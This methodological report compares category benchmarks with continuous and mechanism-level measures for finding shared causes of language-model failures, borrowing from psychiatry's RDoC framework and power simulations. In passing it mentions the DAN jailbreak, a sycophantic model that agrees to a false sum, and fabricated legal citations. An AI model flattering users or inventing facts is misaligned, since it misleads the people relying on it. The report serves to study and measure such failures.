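# Finding shared causes of AI misbehaviour: dimensional and mechanism-level measurement compared with category benchmarks

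## What is being compared, and where does the idea come from?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can invent facts, flatter users, and give dangerous instructions in response to cleverly worded requests. Researchers mostly test for these failures separately, using category benchmarks, which are test sets that each score one named kind of failure. The alternative is to look for causes that several failures share, using dimensional and mechanism-level measures. A dimensional measure is a continuous score on a property that every model has to some degree, with no cut-off between faulty and sound. A mechanism-level measure captures the process that produces the behaviour. For a language model, it usually comes from the internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

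The idea comes from psychiatry. In 2009 the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funds research on mental illness, started the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) programme on the view that the standard diagnoses hide causes that cut across them. Psychiatrists call such causes transdiagnostic, and this report also uses the word for causes that cut across categories of AI failure. Whether the view is right about AI is an empirical question.

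### Diagnosis by checklist

Psychiatrists work mainly from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Both define disorders largely by symptoms. *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* describes how the DSM's fifth edition diagnoses major depression. The manual lists nine symptoms: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a change in weight or appetite; sleeping too little or too much; physical agitation or slowing; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or guilt; trouble concentrating or deciding; and thoughts of death or suicide. To qualify, a patient must have at least five of them, including at least one of the first two.

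People with very different symptoms can meet this rule. There are 256 ways to pick five or more symptoms out of nine. Of these, 29 leave out both core symptoms, and the other 227 count as major depression. Montero-Espinoza (2025) gives the same figure in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*. One patient could have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while another has loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration, thoughts of death and excessive sleep. The only symptom they share is disturbed sleep, and the first patient sleeps too little while the second sleeps too much.

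Real patients also vary widely. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* reports 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people diagnosed with depression, or 3.6 patients per profile. The number of profiles can exceed 227 only if compound symptoms are split, so that insomnia and oversleeping count separately. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives 16,400 possible profiles for depression and 636,120 for post-traumatic stress disorder when every symptom is split as finely as the wording permits. A researcher who compares "depressed" people with healthy ones is therefore averaging over people with many different sets of symptoms, and the average may hide a biological abnormality that only some of them have.

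The other complaint is that many patients carry several labels. *Co-occurring mental and substance use disorders in Australia 2020–2022* (Sunderland, Vescovi and colleagues, 2024) analysed a national survey of 15,893 people. About 46% of those with a mental or substance use disorder in the past year met the criteria for two or more. 75% of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also had social anxiety disorder, but only 20% of people with social anxiety disorder had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers chose not to apply the DSM's rules that exclude some diagnoses when others are present, which probably raised the figures somewhat.

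This kind of overlap could mean that the disorders share a cause, or it could come from the manuals themselves. Montero-Espinoza points out that insomnia and anhedonia (the loss of pleasure) appear on more than one checklist, so a single symptom can count towards two diagnoses. The same ambiguity arises when scores on two AI benchmarks rise and fall together.

NIMH's *About RDoC* describes how researchers have often avoided the overlap between disorders by recruiting only patients with a single "pure" diagnosis, which makes it hard to study what the disorders have in common. NIMH also objects to the cut-off for diagnosis, because people who just miss it resemble those who just qualify, and sorting everyone into "well" and "ill" throws away information about how problems build up.

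The DSM's third edition introduced these checklists of explicit criteria in 1980 because psychiatrists had been disagreeing about diagnoses, and it deliberately left out theories of causes. The criteria improved reliability, meaning that different clinicians more often reached the same diagnosis. *Beyond DSM Categories* also credits the manuals with stabilising communication and making clinical trials and population surveys possible. But the manuals did not establish validity, in the sense that the people under one label have the same condition. The AI literature has begun to repeat the mistake of confusing reliability with validity.

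### What NIMH proposed

RDoC began partly as a response to how grant applications were reviewed. An abstract in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* explains that reviewers gave high priority to DSM disorders, even as evidence accumulated that these diagnoses grouped together dissimilar cases. NIMH's 2008 strategic plan therefore set a goal of studying mental illness along dimensions of measurable behaviour and brain function. Starting in 2009, an internal working group spent more than a year on the outline, and expert workshops filled it in between 2010 and 2012, according to NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

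The result is a grid whose rows fall under six domains of ordinary human functioning: negative valence (responses to threat and loss), positive valence (responses to reward), cognition, social processes, arousal and regulation, and sensorimotor systems. Each domain contains constructs. In psychology, a construct is the property a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score on the test. RDoC's constructs are functions that everyone has rather than disorders, and NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* distinguishes some that people often treat as the same in everyday speech. "Acute threat", or fear, is the response to a danger that is present; "potential threat", or anxiety, is the response to harm that is distant, ambiguous or unlikely. Another construct, reward prediction error, is the gap between the reward a person expected and the reward they received. People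 differ in how they process such gaps, and the hope is that these differences help to explain symptoms under several diagnoses.

The columns of NIMH's *RDoC Matrix* are called units of analysis, meaning kinds of evidence about a construct. They cover genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report, with one more column for experimental tasks. NIMH chose "units" over "levels" to avoid suggesting that genes or circuits are more real than behaviour. In the same way, a language model's activations are one more kind of evidence about the model, and should not automatically be assumed to be the true cause of what it does.

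RDoC is a framework for research. Clinicians do not diagnose with it, and NIMH says it does not intend RDoC to replace the diagnostic manuals. Early statements were more ambitious. *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis* (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013) called it a "research classification system", and in the same year Thomas Insel, then NIMH's director, announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". The essay *RDoC more than a decade later* blames Insel's version for much of the hostility that followed. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include RDoC's leaders, accepts that existing criteria remain the standard in the clinic and adds that NIMH never stopped funding research on diagnostic categories. It suggests treating a diagnosis as a proxy variable, a rough stand-in for something that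 a better measure would capture directly. This claim is weaker than "the categories are wrong" but more useful, because a researcher can test whether a proposed measure improves on the diagnosis.

### The same habit in AI testing

This report uses three failures as its main examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. One such prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who ignores the rules. *DICE* (2025), a proposal for evaluating language models, describes sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's thoughts even when they are harmful. In a minor case, a model answers that seven times eight is 56, then apologises and agrees when the user insists on 54. A model hallucinates when it produces plausible falsehoods, as when a lawyer asks for a precedent and it gives the name and date of a case that doesn't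 exist.

The categories overlap. The model that agrees to 54 has been sycophantic and has also stated a falsehood, so a carelessly designed hallucination test would count its answer too.

Benchmark designers nonetheless put these failures in separate categories. *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has 30 risk domains in six clusters. It groups hallucination with overconfidence and fabricated citations, jailbreaking with malicious code and disinformation, and sycophancy with power seeking and deceptive alignment. A cause shared by all three failures would therefore span three of the six clusters. Developers also report failures separately. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of the model GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists improved robustness to jailbreaks as a separate finding. This separation is sensible for someone deciding whether to release a model,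 since each failure does a different kind of harm.

A few researchers have gone further and written catalogues of AI disorders. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) describes 32 dysfunctions along seven axes and is modelled on psychiatric manuals, with diagnostic criteria and mock-Latin names. It lists hallucination under failures of knowing, as "Synthetic Confabulation". Its failures of alignment include "Parasitic Hyperempathy", which is close to sycophancy and describes a model that puts a user's emotional comfort ahead of accuracy. The paper states explicitly that the comparison with mental illness is an analogy and that overlap ("comorbidity") between its axes is to be expected.

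In the catalogue's pilot test, twelve people read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average they agreed with the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, and two self-described experts reached a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). Twelve people guessing at random would match their own most popular answer about 48% of the time, so the agreement is real but less striking than it looks. The test shows that readers can apply the categories consistently, which was also true of the DSM, but it doesn't show whether two incidents under one label have the same cause.

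Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, raises the related concern that AI researchers have names for hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaking, but no system that relates them to underlying mechanisms. Jeong proposes a medical discipline for AI models, with 15 subdisciplines and a classification modelled on the ICD and DSM, and acknowledges that much of it is still untested. In a companion paper, *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) sorts 20 case reports into five categories meant to reflect mechanism regardless of surface symptom, a step the DSM declined to take. The largest category contains seven conditions, including a refusal to ask clarifying questions, a habit of promising work and not doing it, and sycophancy about medical diagnoses. Jeong traces all seven to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards answers people rate highly, and so may reward seeming helpful over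 being helpful.

This is the kind of shared cause RDoC's founders hoped to find, but so far it is a conjecture. Five of the seven cases are observations of a single AI agent and fall in the lowest of Jeong's four grades of evidence, which covers self-reports and anecdotes. Nobody varied the training to see whether the seven behaviours changed together. Sorting behaviours by mechanism requires knowing the mechanism, and organising a catalogue that way does not establish what it is.

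### One cause, many failures; one failure, many causes

Excessive deference to the user, for example, could cause three kinds of failure. A deferential model might agree with mistaken users (sycophancy), give in to a persistent request for something forbidden (a jailbreak), and supply an answer when it should admit that it has none (hallucination). False information in the training data, in this example, would cause only hallucination.

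The upper cause, with its three arrows, illustrates multifinality, in which one cause produces several visible failures. Hallucination, where two arrows meet, illustrates equifinality, in which several causes produce the same visible failure. Both terms come from general systems theory, as *Complexity and risk factor research in mental disorders* notes, and psychopathology borrowed them. Jeong gives an example of equifinality in which one model hallucinates because its training data contain errors, and another because its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) pushes it to answer even when it is unsure. Rewriting the prompt may help the second model but will do little for the first.

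Deference in this diagram is a latent variable, or factor: an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way several observed scores vary together. A toy calculation shows how the inference works. Put every quantity on a common scale with a variance of 1, and suppose that across many models

- sycophancy = 0.7 × deference + other influences
- jailbreak rate = 0.6 × deference + other influences
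- hallucination = 0.5 × deference + 0.6 × bad data + other influences

where deference, bad data and the other influences are all unrelated to one another. The correlation between two failures is then the product of their weights on deference. It comes to 0.42 for sycophancy and jailbreaks, 0.35 for sycophancy and hallucination, and 0.30 for jailbreaks and hallucination. Among models that were equally deferential, all three correlations would vanish. Factor analysis runs this reasoning backwards, from the correlations to the weights.

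Bad data contribute nothing to these correlations, although they account for more of the variation in hallucination (0.6 squared, or 36%) than deference does (25%). Researchers who look only for causes that failures share would therefore miss the largest single cause of hallucination. But they also cannot tell a deferential model from a misinformed one using hallucination scores alone.

The same three correlations would also appear if deference did not exist but one over-strict judge (the program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure) had scored all three tests, provided its strictness affected some models' scores more than others'. A factor summarises how scores vary together. Calling it a cause takes more evidence, such as an experiment that changes the supposed cause and measures the effect on the failures.

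### Three choices that RDoC bundles together

RDoC contains at least three decisions, and a study can adopt any one of them without the others, though people tend to discuss them as one package.

One question is whether to keep a continuous score or impose a cut-off. NIMH advises researchers to assume dimensionality but allows cut-points where data support them. The choice is less stark for AI than for psychiatry, because a category benchmark usually produces a percentage, which is already continuous. Cut-offs enter when a judge marks each answer as simply a failure or not, and when a developer sets a pass mark for the whole test. A researcher could remove both cut-offs and still be studying only one category of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy.

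Another question is whether to study one failure or many. NIMH wants researchers to work on clinical problems "within or across diagnostic boundaries", so RDoC does not require breadth. An auditor who runs ten pass-or-fail tests on each model and checks which failures occur together is taking a transdiagnostic approach, but still using a cut-off for every test. Breadth also does not guarantee good measurement. Montero-Espinoza shows that the same person can count as anhedonic on one questionnaire and not on another, and argues that research which drops the diagnoses but keeps the old symptom scales still has some of their problems.

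The remaining choice is whether to measure behaviour or an internal process. NIMH encourages researchers to combine several kinds of evidence but does not require a brain measure in every study. In AI, researchers could look inside a model for signs of hallucination alone, which would be a mechanism-level study of a single category. They could also find a common factor behind scores on 20 benchmarks without examining any model's internals.

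Three choices with two options each give eight possible designs. The usual comparison of "categories against dimensions" covers only two of them, which differ on all three choices. If the full RDoC-style design beats the ordinary benchmark, the gain might come from the finer scores alone, in which case looking inside the model was unnecessary.

### What "detects better" means

*A prototype model for evaluating psychiatric research strategies* (2016) argues that verbal argument alone can't settle which strategy is better, because the system under study is too complicated to describe fully in words. It calls for quantitative comparison, which requires a definition of success. In this report, one strategy is better at detection than another if, for the same testing effort, it is more likely to find a real shared cause and produces no more false findings.

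Each part of the definition rules out a trivial way to succeed. A method that always reported a shared cause would never miss one, so the two approaches must have the same false alarm rate before their statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect, can be compared. "Identifying" a cause means saying which failures it affects and which it leaves alone. Noticing that a model misbehaves is a different task. A hallucination benchmark may well be the best way to find out that a model hallucinates, even if it is a poor way to find out why.

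"The same effort" is the hardest part to define. For tests of behaviour, researchers can give each strategy an equal budget of models, prompts and graded answers. Running ten prompts on each of 30 failures costs about as much as running 300 prompts on one, but gives a much noisier score for each failure. Measuring activations requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack for commercial systems, and takes researchers' time as well as computing. A comparison that ignores these requirements will be biased towards the mechanism-level approach.

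## When does a continuous measure find a hidden cause better than a category does?

Researchers can compare the two strategies fairly by simulating patients, setting the cause of each symptom in advance, and counting how often each strategy finds it. Katahira and Yamashita (2017) did this in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Psychiatric Research Strategies*, which builds on their preprint *A prototype model for evaluating psychiatric research strategies*. They found that neither strategy was always better. A category that requires several symptoms at once had more power when a single cause produced all of them, and less when each symptom had its own cause.

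The comparison was uneven, however, because the category could use two or more symptoms while the continuous measure had only one. A continuous average of the same symptoms usually does better than the category, though it also fails badly when the symptoms don't share a cause.

### How the simulation works

Each simulated person has a set of causes, X, and a set of behaviours, Y, which may be symptoms or test scores. The rule that links them is

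Y = WX + noise

where W is a grid of weights. The number in row i and column j gives the strength of cause j's effect on behaviour i, and zero means no effect. The causes and the noise follow normal distributions and are independent of one another. Katahira and Yamashita rescale every behaviour to a variance of 1, so that a cut-off on one behaviour picks out the same share of people whatever the weights. The simulated researcher can't see the causes directly and measures each one with some error. In the standard settings the causes, the noise in each behaviour and the measurement error all have a standard deviation of 1 before the rescaling.

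The simulation imitates research on diagnoses by counting a person as a patient if every behaviour in the category is at least half a standard deviation above the mean. About 31% of people qualify when the category has a single behaviour. The researcher draws 20 patients and 20 controls and runs a t test, which checks whether the average level of a suspected cause differs between the groups. To imitate dimensional research, the researcher draws 40 people at random, regardless of symptoms, and tests whether the suspected cause correlates with a behaviour. Both tests use a significance level of 1%, so an irrelevant cause should produce a false positive in about one study in a hundred, which matched the rate in a run that included such a cause.

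The simulated category requires a patient to have every listed symptom, so it is stricter than the DSM's rule for depression, which requires only some. Katahira and Yamashita left rules like the DSM's for later work. Their category is closer to a label such as "fails all four safety benchmarks".

### Two disorders with a symptom in common

In the first case, Disorder A requires symptoms 1 and 2, and Disorder B requires symptoms 2 and 3. Symptom 2 might be anhedonia, which occurs in both depression and psychosis. The researcher wants to find a cause of this shared symptom.

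In the version the paper calls Case 1-1, each disorder has its own cause. Cause 1 produces symptoms 1 and 2, and cause 2 produces symptoms 2 and 3. Someone with only symptom 2 may well have it because of cause 2, so selecting patients on that symptom alone mixes people affected by different causes. Requiring symptom 1 as well removes many of the people whose symptoms cause 1 does not explain. Katahira and Yamashita measure the separation between groups with Cohen's d, the difference in group means divided by the within-group standard deviation. For the true level of cause 1, d was 1.06 when they selected patients on symptom 2 alone and 1.61 when they required both symptoms. Excluding patients who also had Disorder B raised statistical power slightly further, because cause 2 was a likely explanation for symptom 2 in those patients.

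The dimensional strategy correlated cause 1 with symptom 2. It had more power than the category based on that one symptom, but less than the category based on two symptoms. Including cause 2 in the analysis increased the dimensional strategy's power, but not to the level of the two-symptom category.

In Case 1-2, each symptom has a separate cause, and the order reverses. Symptom 1 carries no information about cause 2, which causes the common symptom. Requiring symptom 1 therefore puts people with high levels of cause 2 into the control group if they lack symptom 1. Cohen's d for the true cause fell from 1.40 with one symptom required to 0.99 with two, and the continuous measure of symptom 2 had the most power.

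This second version can also mislead researchers looking for transdiagnostic causes. Cause 2 affects only one symptom, but that symptom is on both checklists, so patients with Disorder A and patients with Disorder B will both have raised levels of cause 2. A researcher who compares each group with controls will therefore report that the disorders share a cause. The preprint points out that diagnostic categories alone cannot distinguish this from a cause that really affects different symptoms in the two disorders.

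### What a cut-off throws away

Case 2 isolates the effect of the cut-off by using one cause and one symptom. With the standard settings and 40 subjects, the paper's formulas give a power of about 0.78 for the correlation and 0.55 for the t test comparing patients with controls. The correlation uses every subject's exact score, while the t test treats a patient just over the cut-off the same as the most severe patient in the sample.

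MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, illustrate the problem using four people, A to D, on a scale. B and C are close together on either side of the median, with A far below and D far above. After a split at the median, A and B count as equal, and the small difference between B and C counts as much as the large one between A and D.

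Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out the price. If two variables are normally distributed and correlate at r, then cutting one of them into "high" and "low" changes the correlation to

r × h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of people on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a cut at the mean, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the correlation shrinks to 0.798 of its former size. The share of variance explained falls to 64%. Cohen's example is a study of 80 people with a true correlation of 0.30, tested at the 5% level. Its power drops from 0.78 to 0.57, as if the researcher had thrown away 30 of the 80 cases. A cut one standard deviation from the mean costs about 55% of the cases. Cohen noticed that psychiatric researchers often cut near the extreme to make sure a symptom is "actually" present, which is where the loss is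 heaviest.

In AI testing, giving each model a single pass or fail for a whole benchmark discards the detail that a continuous score would keep. Marking each answer as a failure or not loses less, because averaging hundreds of marks makes up for much of the detail missing from each one.

Splitting can also seem to help by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.30, and in 24% of them the correlation rose after a median split. With 300 people this happened in about 4% of samples. So when a split gives a clearer result than the continuous measure in a small sample, that is very weak evidence that the categories are real.

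Splitting two suspected causes into categories can also make a variable with no effect look like a cause. In another of their examples, one variable predicted the outcome, and a second had no effect but correlated with the first. Regression on the continuous scores gave the second variable a weight of zero. After median splits on both, it appeared to have a significant effect (p = 0.02). The split version of the real predictor captured only part of that predictor's influence, and the second variable picked up some of the rest. For anyone trying to identify the cause of an AI failure, this is a more serious problem than lost power, because a larger sample will not fix it.

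### Selecting by category, analysing by score

Cohen found that moving the cut away from the mean reduces power, while Katahira and Yamashita found that it increases power. The results differ because the studies select subjects differently. Cohen takes a fixed random sample, so a high cut leaves few people in the upper group. Katahira and Yamashita recruit 20 people from each side wherever the cut falls, so a high cut gives them 20 unusually severe patients.

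Leaving a gap between the groups has a similar effect. Suppose patients must score above 0.5 and controls below −0.5. By the paper's formulas, the category then has a power of about 0.89 with 40 subjects, compared with 0.78 for a correlation in a random sample, but the study must exclude the 38% of the population who score in between. *Genetics of Depression* describes studies that use this design, such as CONVERGE. They select severe, recurrent cases and exclude people with mild or moderate depression, which increases power by widening the genetic difference between cases and controls.

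The gain comes from choosing extreme people, not from labelling them. When Katahira and Yamashita ran a correlation instead of a t test on the sample selected by category, the correlation had more power at every cut-off they tried in Case 2. In their paper on extreme-groups designs, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) likewise criticise recruiting extremes and then recording only "high" or "low".

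An AI researcher could follow the same plan by running a quick sycophancy test on many models, choosing those with very high and very low scores, and doing the more demanding measurement of internal activations only on those. The analysis should use the actual sycophancy scores. The correlation in such a sample will be larger than the correlation among models in general, so it is good evidence that a relationship exists but a poor estimate of its size.

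### The missing comparison

Case 3 gives several symptoms the same cause and varies how many of them the category requires. Power rises with each added symptom, especially when the noise is large. Noise can easily push one score over a cut-off but is much less likely to push five over at once. When the category requires enough symptoms, it has more power than a correlation with a single symptom, even in the same sample.

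Averaging the five scores would also cancel noise, without discarding information at a cut-off. Katahira and Yamashita did not test this, so the table shows the power to find the target cause when their settings are applied to the two-disorder case, with 40 subjects at the 1% level.

| Measure | One cause behind both symptoms (Case 1-1) | A separate cause for each (Case 1-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Common symptom, cut into a category | 0.34 | 0.55 |
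| Both symptoms, cut into a category | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Common symptom, continuous | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Both symptoms, continuous average | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The category figures come from the published effect sizes, and one of them conflicts with the paper's text. According to the text, the one-symptom category failed in half of the trials of Case 1-1, but the published effect size on the measured cause, 0.71, implies that it failed in about two-thirds.

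When both symptoms share the cause, the continuous average has more power than the two-symptom category (0.87 against 0.69), even though it uses a random sample and the category benefits from selecting patients. Even symptom 1 alone, as a continuous score, would have a power of about 0.78. The dimensional strategy looked weak in the paper because the researcher had to use the one symptom that a second cause also affected.

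When the symptoms have separate causes, the average does badly, though still slightly better than the matching category. Combining symptoms therefore helps only if they share the cause and otherwise hurts, while cutting them into categories loses information either way.

Geneticists had already compared continuous measures with categories directly in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which scan the genome for variants associated with a trait. *Novel Genetic Analysis for Case-Control Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports that, in samples from the general population, clinical cut-offs gave dramatically less statistical power than continuous totals of the same questionnaire items. *Power in GWAS* (2013) argues that psychiatric geneticists, who were calling for larger samples, could also gain considerable power by making better use of the symptom data.

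### Four benchmarks and one cause

A small calculation shows what this means for AI testing. Suppose a researcher suspects that deference to the user drives four kinds of failure, has a benchmark for each, and can measure deference exactly. Put deference on a scale with a variance of 1, and let

benchmark score = deference + noise

with a noise variance of 4, independent across the benchmarks. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which deference accounts for a fifth. Its correlation with deference is 1/√5, or 0.447.

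The number of models the researcher must test is approximately

N = ((2.576 + 0.842) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here 2.576 is the standard normal value for a two-sided test at the 1% level, and 0.842 is the value for 80% power. C is Fisher's transformation of the correlation, which makes its sampling error roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3). For a single benchmark, C is 0.481 and N is 53.4, which rounds up to 54 models.

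A median split multiplies the correlation by 0.798. Averaging four benchmarks keeps the variance from deference at 1 and reduces the noise variance from 4 to 1, so the average has a variance of 2 and a correlation with deference of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Measure | Correlation with deference | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, continuous | 0.447 | 54 |
| One benchmark, split at the median | 0.357 | 87 |
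| Average of four, all affected by deference | 0.707 | 18 |
| Average of four, only one affected | 0.224 | 229 |

Turning the four-benchmark average into a pass or fail at its median would raise the requirement from 18 models to about 32.

The researcher could instead define a category of models that score at least half a standard deviation above the mean on all four benchmarks, and compare them with the rest. Ten or eleven models in each group would be enough, a total close to the 18 needed when using the average. But only about 3% of models would meet the definition, so finding ten would mean testing about 350. That might be acceptable if the benchmarks are easy to run and deference is hard to measure, but it is impossible if only 60 suitable models exist.

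Testing 18 models on four benchmarks takes 72 benchmark runs, while testing 54 models on one takes 54. Averaging four benchmarks is therefore better if models are scarce, and using a single benchmark is better if models are plentiful and each run is expensive. The researcher could also put four times as many prompts into one benchmark. This would reduce the noise as much as averaging four benchmarks does if all the noise came from the choice of prompts, but it would not help if the noise came from other influences on that particular failure.

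### When only one failure has the cause

In the last row of the table, deference affects only one of the four benchmarks, and each of the other three varies just as much from a separate cause. The average contains a quarter of the deference signal and has a variance of 1.25, so the correlation is 0.25/√1.25, or 0.224. The researcher needs 229 models to find the effect using the average, compared with 54 using the benchmark that deference affects. Averaging reduces the number of models needed by 36 if the guess about a shared cause is right, and increases it by 175 if the guess is wrong.

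van der Sluis, Verhage and colleagues (2010), in *Phenotypic Complexity, Measurement Bias, and Poor Phenotypic Resolution*, found the same thing in simulated genetic studies. A total score captures everything the items have to offer only if a single trait underlies them all, the items relate to it equally strongly, and each has the same amount of leftover variance. When those conditions held, the total was as powerful as the correct statistical model. When a gene affected just one of six items, the number of people needed for 80% power rose from about 800 to over 6,000, or to 16,000 when the items were strongly correlated. The higher figure is the more worrying for AI. If a strong common factor runs through the benchmarks, it dominates their average, and a cause specific to one failure becomes harder to see.

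Researchers who do not know which situation they are in can compromise by testing each benchmark separately and tightening the significance level to allow for the extra tests. With four tests at the 0.25% level, the example needs about 68 models if deference affects a single benchmark. If it affects all four, about 32 models give an 80% chance of at least one significant result. This compromise is never the best choice, but it avoids needing 229 models. One significant result out of four does not establish that the cause is shared, because a cause specific to one benchmark would produce the same result.

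van der Sluis, Posthuma and Dolan (2013), in *TATES*, developed a more refined version, which takes the strongest of the separate results after correcting for how closely the measures correlate. They tried it on 20 simulated traits in 2,000 people. The total score had excellent power when a gene acted through one common factor, but its power often fell below 0.10 when the gene acted elsewhere. In nine of the twelve situations they highlight, the combined test had 2.5 to 9 times the power of the total score.

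### Causes that cancel or crowd each other

Sometimes a cause raises a model's score for one kind of failure and lowers its score for another. For example, eagerness to comply may make a model easier to jailbreak but less likely to fail by refusing harmless requests.

Case 4 covers this possibility with two causes and two symptoms:

symptom 1 = cause 1 + c × cause 2 + noise

symptom 2 = c × cause 1 + cause 2 + noise

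When c is zero, each cause has its own symptom. As c moves away from zero in either direction, a measure of symptom 1 alone loses power to detect cause 1, because cause 2 adds noise. The correlation's power falls from about 0.78 at c = 0 to 0.53 at c = 1. The category that requires both symptoms gains power as c rises, because the two symptoms increasingly carry the same information. It loses power when c is negative, because cause 1 then suppresses symptom 2, and many people with a high level of cause 1 don't qualify as patients and are counted as controls.

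A continuous average has the same weakness. At c = −1, adding the two symptoms cancels both causes and leaves only noise. Subtracting one symptom from the other would recover the signal, but the researcher has to suspect that the effects are opposed. Checking the separate correlations before adding the symptoms is a sensible precaution.

Case 5 increases the number of causes behind one symptom. If ten causes contribute equally, the correlation between the symptom and the measured level of any one of them is about 0.21, and a study of 40 people has only about a 10% chance of detecting it. This problem affects categories and continuous scores alike. Measuring the other causes and including them in a multiple regression restores some of the statistical power, and more with each cause added, because the regression can subtract their influence.

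A very large sample also solves the detection problem, but the causes it finds may have little effect. In the preprint's simulation of 10,000 people, the analysis finds one cause among ten almost every time, even at the very strict significance level that geneticists use. But with more than 50 equal causes, fewer than 60% of patients have a higher level of a given cause than the average control, compared with 50% for an irrelevant cause. Removing such a cause would do little for most patients. A very large study of AI models could likewise find shared causes that are real but too weak to be worth fixing.

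In Case 6, Katahira and Yamashita replace the simple formula with a computational model of psychosis, in which a simulated person learns from rewards through the brain chemical dopamine. The model includes two underlying faults. Stray bursts of dopamine can reinforce an unrewarded thought until it dominates, which represents a delusion. A low background level of dopamine makes the person avoid effortful actions, which represents the loss of motivation common in schizophrenia.

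Each fault promoted its own symptom, but frequent bursts also made loss of motivation less likely, so the model resembled the version of Case 4 with opposing effects. Requiring both symptoms gave less power than using either alone, and Katahira and Yamashita conclude that researchers should study the two symptoms separately when they look for these dopamine faults. The delusion-like symptom was also an unreliable sign of its cause, since more than 20% of simulated people did not develop a dominant thought even when bursts were very frequent.

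### How far to trust the assumptions

Katahira and Yamashita advise readers to draw qualitative conclusions from the framework but not use its exact figures to plan sample sizes, because the results depend on the assumed causes. The same caution applies to the benchmark example.

Both tests assume that more of the cause means more of the behaviour. If a failure is common at very low and very high levels of deference but rare in between, the linear correlation can be zero even though deference determines the failure. Comparing the average deference of models that fail and models that don't would also miss the link. A scatter plot would show it, unless someone had already split the scores into two groups.

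Categories work best when a cause has a threshold. Suppose deference has no effect until it is one standard deviation above average, and a fixed effect beyond that point. A yes-or-no measure split at exactly that point would then predict the failure better than the continuous score, whose correlation with the failure would be only 0.662 times as large. Cohen accepts that such step-shaped relationships exist, but recommends keeping the full scores and fitting the curve directly, which also avoids having to know where the step is.

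Researchers can check whether the severe end of a scale differs in kind from the rest. *Genomic Taxometric Analysis of Negative Emotionality and Major Depressive Disorder* cuts a continuous neuroticism score at many points and compares the genetics on either side of each cut. It found that the genetics changed gradually with severity. If severe cases have partly different causes from mild ones, a single correlation across the whole range will hide the difference. Moving the cut-off lets researchers see how the results change with severity, which they couldn't do with one cut-off fixed in advance.

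The errors on the four benchmarks must also be independent. If they correlated at 0.5, perhaps because one judge scored all four benchmarks, averaging would remove less noise and the researcher would need about 36 models instead of 18. The formula also treats the models as independent subjects, but models built from the same base are not independent.

A continuous score also has to separate the models the researcher is comparing. In another simulation by van der Sluis and colleagues, which used a sample of the general population, nine questions of middling difficulty had 77% of the power of a full set of 27, while nine questions that only extreme people would endorse had 52%. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores between 0% and 2% is technically continuous, but it barely distinguishes most of them.

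The most demanding assumption is that the researcher already has a candidate cause and can measure it. If the measurement of deference contained as much noise as signal, as in Katahira and Yamashita's standard settings, the single benchmark would need about 112 models instead of 54, and the four-benchmark average about 42 instead of 18. With no measure of deference, the researcher would have to infer it from the correlations among the benchmarks. Two benchmarks correlate at only 0.2 (0.447 squared), and detecting that correlation takes about 287 models. Averaging the benchmarks in pairs and correlating the two averages reduces this to about 100, which is still more than five times the 18 that the four-benchmark average needs with an exact measure of deference.

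## What did psychiatry find when it looked for shared causes?

Psychiatric disorders share much of their genetic risk. Geneticists established this mainly by comparing ordinary diagnoses, not RDoC's constructs, in very large samples. RDoC's founders hoped that laboratory tasks and brain scans would reveal the processes behind the overlap. Those methods have been less successful, partly because many measure individuals poorly, and researchers still disagree about what the disorders have in common.

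### Shared genes in 14 disorders

In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues (2025) combined genome-wide association studies covering 1,056,201 cases. For each pair of disorders, they calculated a genetic correlation, which measures how far the common gene variants that raise the risk of one also raise the risk of the other. The method can combine separate studies, so no patient needs to have both disorders. Illness cannot have caused the variants, because people have them from conception. But a correlation can still be ambiguous, since two diagnoses that both list insomnia as a symptom will both be linked to gene variants for insomnia.

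A factor analysis of these correlations produced five factors. One covers schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The others cover depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (the "internalizing" disorders); autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder; anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder; and substance use. On average, the five factors explained about 66% of a disorder's genetic variance. Tourette's syndrome was the main exception, with 87% of its genetic variance unexplained.

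The geneticists then searched for variants that distinguish patients with one disorder from patients with another. They found 412 such differences across 75 pairs of disorders, and more than 99% were between disorders on different factors. This supports the grouping, though the method couldn't test the three internalizing pairs because their genetic correlations were too high. Psychiatrists have long argued over whether schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are separate illnesses, and the two are hard to tell apart by common gene variants.

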